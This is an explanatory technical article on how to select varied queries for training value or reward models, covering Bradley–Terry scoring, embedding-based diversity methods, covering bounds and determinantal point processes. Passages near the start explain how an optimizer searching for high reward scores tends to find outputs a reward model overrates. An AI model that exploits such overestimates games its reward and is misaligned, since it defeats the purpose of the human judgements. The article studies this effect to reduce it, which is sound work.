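# Diversity sampling and scenario matrices for covering possible futures

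## Why a value model needs questions about imagined futures

A value model is a computer model that learns from human judgements to predict how good an outcome is. Researchers show people several outcomes, record which ones they prefer, and fit the model to those preferences. The model can then score any outcome, including those nobody has judged. When developers use the scores to train an AI system, they call the value model a reward model and the procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls RLHF an important tool for deploying the latest machine learning systems.

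Today's reward models mostly score chatbot answers. A value model could in principle also score whole futures, such as the state of a town or country several decades from now. People can only judge these futures from descriptions, so someone has to decide which descriptions to write. Diversity sampling and scenario matrices are two families of methods for choosing a varied set, so that people judge more than the few futures that come to mind first.

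### How judgements become scores

A query is one described future, or a pair of them, that a person judges. For example, five yes/no factors could describe a town in 2080: whether residents make decisions by vote, whether they own property in common, whether most people work, whether people live longer than 120 years, and whether the population is above one million. A query might present two such towns that differ only in whether residents own property in common, and the person would judge which is better.

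If people give ratings, say from 0 to 10, fitting means adjusting the model until its scores come close to the ratings. Reward models more often learn from pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual link between scores and choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two futures. The probability that a person prefers A is then

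P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two futures with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scored future a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every future's score changes no prediction, because only the differences between scores matter.

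The simplest value model for the town gives each factor a weight and adds up the weights of the factors that are present. When a person compares two towns, any factor the towns share or both lack cancels out of the difference. If every query paired two towns with ordinary lifespans, the weight on long life would cancel out of every comparison, and any value for it would fit the data equally well. The model would still give a score to a town of 150-year-olds, but that score would depend on where the fitting procedure started or on a bias in the procedure, such as one toward small weights.

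Real reward models are neural networks built on language models, and they have far more than five weights to determine. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 numbers per text for LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model. Such a network works on new texts because it can apply a judgement about one text to similar ones. But each extended judgement is a guess, and ordinary cases may not reveal that it is wrong. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem. Two moral theories can agree about every common situation and disagree only in rare ones, so judgements of common situations cannot distinguish them.

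### Why an optimizer makes the guesses matter

A bad guess about very long-lived towns does little harm while the value model scores only ordinary towns, but it can do more once an optimizer uses the scores. An optimizer is any process that searches for the outcome the value model scores highest, such as a training procedure, a planning program, or a person who generates a hundred candidates and keeps the top one. Such a search passes over typical candidates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this effect in language models, where stronger optimization may lead the system to produce responses less like the ones people labelled, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

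*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple numerical example. A system can produce three outputs. The first two each appear 49% of the time and have true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has true quality 0.4. The reward model mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that the third output has a lot of, so it scores the three outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. It correctly ranks the two outputs that make up 98% of what the system produces, but gives its highest score to the third, which is the worst.

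Now let an optimizer draw several outputs and keep whichever scores highest. Simple probability gives the average true quality of what it keeps:

| Outputs drawn | Average true quality of the one kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.47 |

A little search helps because the reward model correctly distinguishes the first output from the second, but a lot of search hurts because a hundred draws have an 87% chance of including the rare bad output, and the optimizer picks it whenever it appears. Someone who checked this reward model on a few dozen random outputs could easily conclude that it was fine.

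Only some flaws in a value model have this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks all outputs correctly, so no amount of search on it can mislead. Errors do damage when they correlate with what the search favours. A search for high scores favours overestimates by construction, so it will tend to find any that exist among unjudged cases.

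Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten openly available reward models score about 7,500 things, people and concepts as answers to a question about which was the greatest ever. Nearly all the models came from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. The items came from a website whose visitors choose which of two they rank higher, and the visitors had ranked "Universe" first. Five of the reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The rank correlation between reward models and visitors averaged 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Some of that gap arises because the visitors were not a representative sample and answered a slightly different question, but those differences are unlikely to explain why a model ranked "Sports bra" first.

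This matters more the more capable the optimizer is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a very capable optimizer of outcomes needs an impractically large amount of information about human preferences to be safe, while random or simple behaviour is harmless.

### Why someone has to choose the queries

Human judgements cost too much to collect for every kind of future. AI judgements are far cheaper, as Liu and colleagues note, but they carry the AI judge's bias into the value model. Adding more judgements also helps less than one might expect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the true improvement an optimizer can achieve grows at best with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons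 to a million raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4. The paper's mathematical model assumes that the worth of each response is independent of every other, so judging one gives no information about those outside the data. Real futures, however, resemble one another, and every method of choosing queries relies on this to let a judgement of one future stand in for judgements of similar ones.

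The next most obvious response is to draw at random from a large candidate pool, meaning all the described futures from which queries can come. Random draws mostly reproduce whatever is common in the pool. Suppose that a pool of town descriptions is mildly lopsided, with each of five yes/no factors taking its usual value in 80% of the descriptions, independently of the others. The five factors allow 2⁵ = 32 different towns. The most common town makes up 33% of the pool, while the town that is unusual in all five respects makes up one description in 3,125. Deliberately choosing 32 descriptions can cover all 32 towns, but 32 random draws reach only about 12 of them on average, because about ten of the draws are the most common town.

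Actual pools may well be worse than that, especially if a language model writes them. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) had ten language models write short stories from prompts on a web forum, and compared them with stories that people had written from the same prompts. Each test was to pick which of two candidate stories was closer to a given story. When a language model had written the given story, the human-written candidate was picked only 9% to 17% of the time. Raising the randomness setting hardly changed this, and neither did negative prompting, which means telling the model what to avoid. The stories were 200 to 300 words long and not specifically about the future, so the percentages will not transfer to descriptions of towns, though the sameness probably will.

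Sameness of this kind limits what a value model can learn. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement about which chatbot answers they liked, along two dimensions from earlier research on world values. One dimension runs from answers that lean on religion and tradition to secular answers, and the other from answers that stress economic and physical security to answers that stress self-expression. The researchers then drew sets of four answers from language models, the most a person is usually shown at once. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one that stressed security. When a set had no such answer, people who would have preferred one could not express that preference, and the standard training methods the researchers tried on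 such data failed to learn it.

Zhang and colleagues remedied this simply by asking a single model to write all four answers together and to make them represent diverse values, without naming any values. The two figures rose to 60% and 53%. For learning people's varied preferences, one model with this instruction did much better than independent draws from 21 different models, so the earlier approach had needed deliberate variety rather than more sources. The researchers knew that variety had improved because they had two named dimensions to measure it on.

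### Two ways of getting variety

Machine learning researchers usually start from a pool of candidates and select from it by distance or similarity. A language model turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, so that texts the model treats as similar lie close together. An algorithm then picks a subset that is well spread out. Clustering sorts the pool into groups and takes a representative of each. A core-set is a selection that leaves no candidate far from a chosen one. A determinantal point process draws whole sets at random but makes sets of dissimilar items more probable. With these methods, nobody needs to say in advance which differences between futures are important, because the embedding determines how much each difference counts. But possibly nobody knows how much weight it gives to each one. These methods also cannot select a future that is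 missing from the pool.

Foresight practitioners, who help governments and companies prepare for the future, build imagined futures by combining named factors. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) traces the rise of the practice to Shell in the early 1970s, whose planners had worked through a disruption of the oil supply before the 1973 embargo. A typical workshop today crosses the two most uncertain factors to get four themes. Morphological analysis keeps more factors. It lists the possible levels of each in a table, the scenario matrix, and takes one level from every factor to make a combination, or cell. Analysts then use consistency checks, usually pair by pair, to remove cells whose levels could not occur in the same future. The town's matrix has five factors with two levels each, which gives 32 cells, some describing towns that no writer would have thought of. Each further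 yes/no factor doubles the number of cells. *Polyscene* treats war or peace between each of 15 pairs of countries as a factor, which already allows 32,768 combinations, while a workshop usually writes up three to five scenarios.

### The town whose residents cannot leave

Both traditions deliberately vary some features of the future and not others. A way in which futures can differ is a covered dimension if the selection method represents and deliberately varies it, and an uncovered dimension if the method does not represent it. Coverage is how fully the chosen queries reach the regions of the space formed by the covered dimensions. In the town example, the five factors are the covered dimensions, and a set of queries that includes all 32 cells has complete coverage.

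Nobody listed residents' freedom to leave the town among the five yes/no factors. Suppose that a large panel judges all 32 cells without mistakes, and that a value model fits their judgements perfectly. Adding freedom to leave as a sixth factor would split each cell in two, making 64, and the panel's answers don't record which version each person had in mind. Suppose also that the panel liked towns of more than a million people. An optimizer then searches through complete plans for a town, and every complete plan has to specify whether residents can leave, even if nobody asked the panel about it. Locking the gates is one way to keep the population above a million. Does complete coverage of the five factors limit how bad the highest-scoring town can be on the sixth?

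## Measuring distance between futures and choosing representatives by clustering

Selection methods that use embeddings don't need a list of factors, so in principle they could detect a difference that nobody listed, such as whether residents can leave the town. They can do this only if some descriptions mention the town's gates and the embedding places the town with open gates noticeably far from the same town with locked gates.

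### From a description to a point

An embedding model is usually a language model that its developers have trained further to produce embeddings. It splits a description into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of numbers for each token, based on the token and the surrounding text. It then averages these lists, or keeps only the last one, to get a single list for the whole description. If that list has 4,096 numbers, the description becomes a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

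Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two such lists, treated as arrows from the origin. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the tips of the arrows. Software often scales every arrow to length 1, and then each measure determines the other, as Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, point out:

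distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine

A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of 0.28, and a cosine of 0.3 to a distance of 1.18. Both measures rank a text's neighbours in the same order.

Cosine similarities are not comparable across embedding models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) examined pairs of sentences that people had rated as nearly unrelated. The pairs' cosines were between 0.2 and 0.8 for most models, but between 0.6 and 1 for one family. Anyone who sets a cutoff for "too similar" has to set it again after changing the embedding model.

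### Near neighbours with opposite meanings

Embedding distance can track the overall meaning of long texts well. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared embedding distances between ten-round stretches of discussion among language models with two AI evaluators' judgements of how similar the stretches were in meaning, and found a strong association for both evaluators. Embedding distance would probably also separate long town descriptions sensibly by subject.

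Embeddings do much worse on small changes of wording that reverse the meaning. Cao used a tool to negate sentences, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white", and compared each original with its negation and with another sentence of known similarity. On average across models, the original was closer to its negation than to a roughly equivalent sentence 52% of the time. When the other sentence was a close paraphrase, the negation was still closer in about 23% of cases. Cao concludes that topic and sentence structure affect these embeddings more than negation does.

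Software that relies on such distances has the same problem. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check meant to flag rewrites that changed the meaning of an instruction. It flagged a rewrite if the cosine similarity fell below 0.60. Frias made 56 edits that broke the meaning, and the check flagged none of them. Replacing "withhold" with "administer" in an instruction about a study drug left the cosine at 0.96. Frias also tested a filter that removes near-duplicate documents, and it dropped the document that disagreed with the original between 20% and 90% of the time. A similar filter on a pool of futures could discard the town with locked gates as a copy of the town with open ones, so nobody would be asked about it.

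Part of the trouble is that people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by rewriting nearly everything. In Frias's texts, a reversed instruction shared about 72% of its vocabulary with the original, and a faithful restatement about 6%. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that kept just as many of the original words, the two best of nine embedding setups gave the paraphrase the higher similarity 79% to 90% of the time. The setup used in the deployed check did no better than chance. These tests used only ten pairs of each kind, but they suggest that some embeddings do capture the difference between reversing an instruction and restating it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds the same in models that embed both images and text, where adding "not" shifts the embedding in a fairly consistent direction but the similarity score barely reflects the shift.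 Cao improved the results by giving more weight to the embedding dimensions that respond to negation, an approach that works when someone already knows which distinction is important.

Negation is only one such distinction. Rizwan and colleagues tested several models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, on descriptions with one small edit. The models usually detected a change to the main object, but performed poorly when the edit changed an attribute, such as colour or size, or swapped who did what to whom. The descriptions of a town whose council controls the police and a town whose police control the council use almost the same words, so an embedding may well place them close together.

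A single detail can also change how people judge a situation. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took moral dilemmas and altered one aspect of each, for example by turning a stranger into a family member. The edits were minimal and left the same two actions to choose between. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the changes made people 8 to 12 percentage points more willing to break the moral rule at stake.

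The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it changes people's judgement. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found far bigger effects from smaller edits. People gave an average moral rating of −2.94 to someone who cut off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and 0.48 when the last words were "to shave him". Other edits hardly changed the rating. Driving an hour out of one's way to pick up a friend scored 3.14, and driving a second scored 3.01.

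Embeddings can also exaggerate irrelevant differences. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Proxy Presumption* that embedding distances mix whatever a researcher wants to measure with topic, style and authorship. If several writers describe a set of towns, the towns selected could differ in the prose style of their descriptions and little else. Rewriting every description to one template would remove much of this stylistic variation. Researchers can also fit a distance measure to people's judgements of which futures are alike.

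### Distances from the value model itself

A general text embedding gives the same distances whatever people turn out to value. An alternative is to take the numbers from inside the value model. A typical reward model ends by multiplying a list of features z by a list of weights w and adding up the results, so r(A) = w · z(A). It follows that

|r(A) − r(B)| ≤ |w| × |z(A) − z(B)|

Two towns with very different scores therefore cannot lie close together in the model's features. Sener and Savarese (2017) measured distance between images this way, using the last layer of the classifier they were training. Their paper, *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, brought core-sets to neural networks.

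The drawback is that these features partly reflect the judgements people have already given. If no comparison has involved locked gates, the fitting has done nothing to separate towns with open gates from towns with locked ones. Reward models also handle unfamiliar preferences poorly. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on picking, from four responses, the one that suited a user's request for a particular style. The best model succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

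Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, go a step further. Their method, BADGE, represents each possible query by how much its answer would change the model. The answer is still unknown, so BADGE assumes that the model's current prediction is right and computes the gradient, meaning the direction and size of the change that fitting to this answer would make to the last layer's weights. Ash and colleagues designed it for classifiers. Applied to a pair of futures under the Bradley–Terry model, it gives a change in the direction of

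g = (1 − p) × (z(A) − z(B))

where A is the future the model favours and p is the probability it gives to a person preferring A. With p = 0.5, g is half the difference between the features. With a three-point lead, p is 0.95 and g is only a twentieth of the difference. A pair that the model is unsure about therefore gets an arrow ten times as long as an equally dissimilar pair that it is confident about.

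BADGE then picks queries one at a time at random, with probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest query already picked. This favours long arrows that point in new directions. Across seven datasets and several network types, BADGE generally did as well as or better than the alternatives. Ash and colleagues also tried scoring whole batches by a determinant, which gave almost the same accuracy but took much longer to run. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (Bıyık, Anari and colleagues, 2019) uses the same measure of diversity.

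BADGE has a serious weakness when used with value models, because it relies on the model's uncertainty being high where its predictions are wrong. If the model overrates some kind of town with high confidence, p is close to 1 and the arrow is short, so BADGE will seldom select such towns for labeling, but an optimizer will tend to choose them because their predicted value is too high.

### k-means: one query per cluster

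Once every candidate is a point, the simplest way to choose k varied queries is to sort the pool into k clusters and ask about one member of each. The usual algorithm is k-means:

1. Pick k starting centres, for example k candidates at random.
2. Assign every candidate to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average position of its candidates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no candidate changes cluster.
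5. Ask people about the candidate nearest to each centre, since the centre itself is only a list of numbers and has no text.

Suppose six town descriptions lie on a line, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 2, D at 7, E at 8 and F at 16. A real embedding has far more dimensions, but the steps are the same. With two clusters and starting centres at C and D, the algorithm puts A, B and C in one cluster and D, E and F in the other. The centres move to 1 and 10.3, and no town changes cluster. The queries are B and E, the towns nearest the centres.

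k-means tries to make the sum of squared distances to the centres small, though a different start can lead to a different result. Common kinds of town contribute many terms to the sum and so attract centres. Sener and Savarese give a similar explanation for why a clustering method did poorly in their image experiments. Cluster centres tended to be the sort of image that the first random sample had already covered, so the method missed the unusual ones.

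### Greedy k-center: always take the farthest

The covering radius of a selection is the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen candidate. Sener and Savarese frame core-set selection as the k-center problem, which is to choose k candidates that minimize this radius. Solving it exactly is impractical for large pools, but a greedy method is simple. It starts with any candidate, or with those people have already judged, and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from everything chosen so far until the budget runs out.

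For the six towns with a budget of three, starting from A, the distances to the nearest chosen town are:

| Town | Position | After A | After adding F | After adding E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| E | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| F | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

F is farthest from A, so it comes next. E is 8 from both A and F, and every other town is closer to one of them, so E comes third. The final radius is 2, because C is 2 away from A. The best choice, B, E and F, would have given a radius of 1, so the greedy radius is exactly twice the best possible.

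The greedy method's radius is never more than twice the best possible radius. Suppose the method ends with a radius of R. Some candidate is then at least R from every chosen one. The k chosen candidates are also at least R from one another, because the method never adds a candidate closer than R to its earlier picks. So these k + 1 candidates are all at least R apart. Any choice of k centres must cover two of them with the same centre, which must be at least R/2 from one of the two. The best possible radius is therefore at least R/2.

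Some programs use 1 − cosine as the distance. For vectors of length 1, this is half the squared Euclidean distance, so these programs pick the same candidates as they would with Euclidean distance, given the same starting point. Because the distance is squared, the factor of two becomes a factor of four when measured in 1 − cosine.

### Facility location: the highest total similarity

The k-center radius depends entirely on the worst-covered candidate. Facility location instead adds up how well the selection represents every candidate. Its name comes from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. Write s(i, j) for the similarity between candidates i and j, with 0 as the lowest value. The score of a selection S is

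F(S) = sum over all candidates i of the largest s(i, j) with j in S

Let the similarity of two towns be 4 minus their distance, or 0 if they are more than 4 apart. Choosing B scores 3 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, a total of 10, the highest of any single town. Adding D or E raises the total by 7, and then adding F raises it by 4. With a budget of two, the greedy method selects B and either D or E.

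Adding a candidate never lowers the score, and the gain from adding it can only shrink as the selection grows. For any score with these two properties, called monotonicity and submodularity, the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with the same number of queries. This is because adding the best set of k queries to the current selection would close the whole gap between their scores. Since gains can only shrink as the selection grows, at least one of those k queries would close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best score, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%.

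The guarantee covers only the total score. B and D already score 17 of the 21 points possible with three queries, even though neither resembles F.

### Outliers and dense regions

With a budget of two queries, greedy k-center starting from A uses the second on F. That may be a good use of the query if F is an original but coherent vision of a town. The query is wasted if F is far from everything else because a language model garbled the description.

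Small budgets make this worse. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which core-set selection picks five points from 600, and all five are outliers. Sener and Savarese had already proposed a version that may leave a few candidates uncovered, and they set the limit at one in 10,000.

Density-based methods instead look for typical candidates. TypiClust, the method of *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022), groups the pool into clusters, estimates how crowded each candidate's surroundings are, and picks typical candidates from different clusters. ProbCover, from Yehuda and colleagues, fixes a radius and repeatedly picks the candidate with the most uncovered candidates inside it. With a radius of 1, it picks B, which covers A, B and C, and then D or E, either of which covers both D and E. These two queries cover five of the six towns,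 while k-center's A and F would cover only three. ProbCover's score is also monotone and submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies to it.

Typical examples are most useful when only a few judgements can be made. *Active Learning on a Budget* finds that the opposite strategy is suitable when many can be made, and *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) confirms that picking the least typical examples then beats random choice.

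These experiments measure a classifier's accuracy on ordinary test images. A value model that an optimizer will search must instead be accurate on whichever futures score highest, and those may be rare. This is a reason to have someone read the outliers and discard the garbled ones, rather than let a density-based method skip them all.

### What a covering radius guarantees

Covering would be very valuable if a judgement of one future reliably limited the error on its neighbours. Under the following assumptions it does:

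- The value v of a future changes by at most L per unit of distance, so |v(A) − v(B)| ≤ L × d(A, B) for any two futures.
- Every future lies within a distance r of one that people have judged.
- Every judgement equals the true value.

Suppose value changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every future is within distance r of a judged one. If we give a future A the value of its nearest judged future S, the error |v(S) − v(A)| is at most L × d(S, A), and so at most L × r. In the six-town example, if value changes by at most half a point per unit of distance, a radius of 2 limits the error to one point.

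Sener and Savarese prove a related bound on a classifier's average error over the pool. They assume that the classifier makes no mistakes on the chosen examples, which they admit is not entirely realistic. In their bound, as in this one, an extra judgement helps only if it reduces the radius.

The evidence on wording counts against the assumption about L. Changing "shame" to "shave" moved the average rating by 3.42 points. If the two sentences have a cosine of 0.96, like Frias's instructions about the study drug, they lie 0.28 apart, and L must be at least 3.42 / 0.28, or about 12 points per unit. Two texts with a cosine of 0.3 lie 1.18 apart, so copying the rating of one to the other could be wrong by about 14 points. The average ratings in the study lie between about −4 and 4, so a 14-point limit on the error doesn't rule out any rating in that range. To keep the error below one point,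 every future would need a judged neighbour with a cosine of about 0.997, which in practice means nearly the same text.

Sometimes no value of L is large enough. A description that never mentions the gates fits both the open town and the locked one, so the distance between them is zero. If people would value the two towns differently, the first assumption fails, and having people judge more descriptions doesn't fix it.

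The second assumption is about every future, but the selection methods only use the futures in the pool. Greedy k-center can shrink the radius to almost nothing for 10,000 written descriptions, and an optimizer could still construct a town unlike any of them.

Judgements are also noisy. In Schröder and colleagues' study, ratings of the beard sentences had standard deviations of about 2 points. Averaging over 25 people would leave a typical error of about 0.4 points, which adds to L × r. Real value models also do more than copy the nearest judgement. If a model matches every judgement and its scores change by at most M per unit of distance, the bound becomes (L + M) × r. For neural networks, the available limits on M can be very large. Sener and Savarese's limit for image classifiers is multiplied by the same factor for each layer, so a factor of 2 over 16 layers gives 65,536.

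Yehuda and colleagues prove a version for yes/no or category judgements that tolerates some failures. It calls a candidate pure if everything within the chosen radius has the same correct label. The error rate from copying the nearest label is then at most

(share of futures not covered) + (share of futures not pure)

If 90% of futures are covered and 95% are pure, copying is wrong for at most 15% of them. This bound is useful for futures drawn at random, but much less useful for futures an optimizer chooses, because all of those could come from the 15%. Purity is also hard to check before people have given their judgements. Yehuda and colleagues estimate it by treating clusters in the embedding as if they were labels. If "shame" and "shave" landed in the same cluster, the estimate would count them as agreeing.

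### How the number of queries grows

The number of queries needed for a small radius grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Dividing each axis into ten intervals and asking one query per box takes 10³ = 1,000 queries for three axes and 10¹⁰, or ten billion, for ten. Halving the width of the intervals multiplies the number of queries by 8 in three dimensions and by 1,024 in ten.

The ten billion queries in ten dimensions would still leave larger gaps than the thousand in three. If each axis has length 1 and each query sits in the middle of its box, the corners of the box are 0.09 from the query in three dimensions and 0.16 in ten.

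Text embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but real descriptions do not fill that space evenly, and people's values may depend on only a few directions in it. Extra assumptions can further reduce how much a model has to learn. If each of the ten axes contributes to a future's value separately, the model has to learn only nine differences per axis plus one baseline, and 91 well-chosen ratings could determine them all. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that the axes don't interact. If a large population were good in a free town but terrible in a locked one, the 91 ratings could not reveal it.

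### Evidence from selecting training data

Researchers have tested diversity most thoroughly as a way of choosing training data, and the results suggest that it works best when combined with other methods. In *Data-DPO*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models to answer questions about images using a small part of a dataset, and to match the performance of models trained on all of it. In one experiment, they sorted Vision-Flan, a pool of about 186,000 examples, into 2,000 clusters and took 5% of each cluster by greedy k-center, starting from the example nearest the cluster's centre. They trained the target model for a single step on batches of these examples, recorded which examples it improved on most, and fitted a small scoring model to predict this improvement across the whole pool.

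The final selection adds one example at a time, always the one with the highest sum of three scores. Preference is the scoring model's prediction. Quality is a rating by a separate AI model. Diversity is 1 minus the cosine with the most similar example already selected, so a near-copy earns almost nothing. Sun and colleagues then left out some of the scores to see what each one contributed. The results below are for 10% of the data, averaged over a set of image-and-text benchmarks, with 100 standing for training on everything:

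| Basis for selection | Benchmark performance |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 95.30 |
| Diversity | 95.12 |
| Preference | 92.33 |
| Quality | 98.96 |
| Preference and quality | 93.25 |
| Preference and diversity | 99.26 |
| Quality and diversity | 100.21 |
| All three | 102.63 |

Diversity alone did no better than random choice. Adding it to preference raised the score by 6.9 points, and adding it to preference and quality together raised it by 9.4, but adding it to quality alone raised it by only 1.3. Sun and colleagues explain that preference tends to pick easy examples from a narrow region, and diversity spreads the selection out again.

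Differences of that size could be chance, since random choice scored over a point lower with 15% of the data (93.82) than with 10% (95.30). Replacing the embedding model with a larger one from the same family lowered the score at 10% from 102.63 to 100.36, which could also be chance.

Older experiments also give little support to selecting for diversity alone. Ash and colleagues found that core-set selection often did worse than random choice on complex data when the type of network was not suited to images. They attributed this to the distance measure, because choosing points that are far apart in features that mean little can produce a less representative sample than random choice does.

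The Data-DPO scores measure benchmark performance, not safety under optimization. Sun and colleagues did not fit a value model to human judgements of outcomes, or test one against an optimizer searching for outcomes it overrates. Their result is a reason to expect that varied queries, chosen with some attention to quality, would produce a value model that does better on typical futures.

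## Sampling varied sets with determinantal point processes

Data-DPO adds its quality and diversity scores, so it can select a highly rated description even if it nearly copies one already selected. A determinantal point process (DPP) multiplies quality by diversity instead. It gives every possible set of candidates a probability, and a set with two identical candidates has probability zero, however good they are. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2012) traces the idea to physics, where DPPs model fermions, particles such as electrons that cannot share a state.

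### The determinant as a squared volume

A DPP starts from a kernel L, a table of similarity scores between every two candidates. Suppose a pool holds descriptions of a harbour town, a ferry town much like it, and a mining town. Each embedding has length 1, and the similarity is the cosine:

| | Harbour | Ferry | Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ferry | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Mining | 0 | 0 | 1 |

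For a set A, let L_A be the part of this table that has only the rows and columns of A's members. The probability of drawing exactly A is

P(A) = det(L_A) / det(L + I)

where I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The denominator is the same for every set and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The determinant, det, turns a square table into a single number, which for two candidates i and j is

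det(L_A) = L_ii × L_jj − L_ij²

The pair of harbour and ferry towns has a weight of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The pair of harbour and mining towns has a weight of 1 − 0² = 1, so a DPP draws it about five times as often.

The determinant is a squared volume. Two arrows of length 1 form two sides of a parallelogram. If they are at right angles, the parallelogram is a square with area 1, and the determinant is 1. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, they are about 26° apart and the area is 0.44, so the determinant is 0.19. Three arrows form the edges of a slanted box, which has zero volume when one arrow lies in the plane of the other two.

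The entries of a kernel have to be consistent with one another. If the mining town also had a similarity of 0.9 to the ferry town, it could be at most 52° from the harbour town, so their similarity would have to be at least 0.62. If someone filling in the table by hand left that similarity at 0, the determinant for the three towns would be −0.62, and a probability cannot be negative. A kernel of dot products between embeddings is always consistent.

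### Quality, set size and earlier queries

To include quality, Kulesza and Taskar give each candidate i a score q_i and multiply each similarity S_ij by both candidates' scores:

L_ij = q_i × S_ij × q_j

The weight of a set then splits into two factors:

det(L_A) = (product of q_i² over the members of A) × det(S_A)

A reviewer could use the quality score q to make garbled outliers less likely to be sampled, without penalizing descriptions that are original but coherent. Lowering a garbled description's quality from 1 to 0.1 divides the weight of every set containing it by 100.

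A plain DPP leaves the size of the set to chance. With the three towns it draws 1.25 descriptions on average, and 16% of the time it draws none. Kulesza and Taskar (2011), in *k-DPPs*, fix the size at k by dividing each determinant by the sum over all sets of k candidates. For k = 2, the three towns give:

| Pair | Weight | Probability | Weight if the ferry town has q = 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
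| Harbour, ferry | 0.19 | 9% | 0.76 | 13% |
| Harbour, mining | 1 | 46% | 1 | 17% |
| Ferry, mining | 1 | 46% | 4 | 69% |

DPPs can also account for earlier queries. If people have already judged the harbour town, each remaining candidate's weight is the determinant for the set containing that candidate and the harbour town. The ferry town gets 0.19 and the mining town gets 1, so the next query is about the mining town 84% of the time. Geometrically, conditioning on earlier queries removes the part of each remaining arrow that lies along the arrows already chosen. The result is another DPP, so the same software can select every later batch.

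The kernel can come partly from human judgement. Kulesza and Taskar showed people five image search results and two further candidates, and asked which candidate was less similar to the five. They kept only the cases where at least four of five judges agreed, about half the total. They fitted a mixture of k-DPPs to these answers, using 55 kernels based on features such as colour and texture. The mixture predicted people's choices significantly better than a common rule that adds results one at a time. A similar mixture for towns could learn that people see open and locked gates as very different, but only if at least one of its kernels responds to gates.

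### Drawing a set and finding the most probable one

There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten queries from 200, so a program cannot list them all. Exact sampling from a k-DPP avoids the list:

1. Decompose the kernel into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with a size (its eigenvalue).
2. Draw k of these directions at random, with probability proportional to the product of their sizes.
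3. Draw one candidate, with probability proportional to the squared length of its projection onto the space of the chosen directions.
4. Remove that candidate's direction from the space, and repeat step 3 until there are k candidates.

For the three towns, the sizes are 1.9 for what the harbour and ferry towns share, 0.1 for how they differ, and 1 for the mining town. With k = 2, the program draws the directions with sizes 1.9 and 1 about 87% of the time. When it does, it always returns the mining town and one of the other two.

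The decomposition takes the most computation. Standard methods need on the order of N³ operations for N candidates, or about a trillion for a pool of 10,000. *A Faster Sampler for Discrete Determinantal Point Processes* (2022) reports that this falls to about N × p² if the kernel comes from p features per candidate, but warns that rounding errors can make the fixed-size version unstable for large pools or large sets. Bıyık and colleagues instead approximate the draw by starting from a good set and repeatedly swapping one member for another, favouring swaps that lead to a larger determinant.

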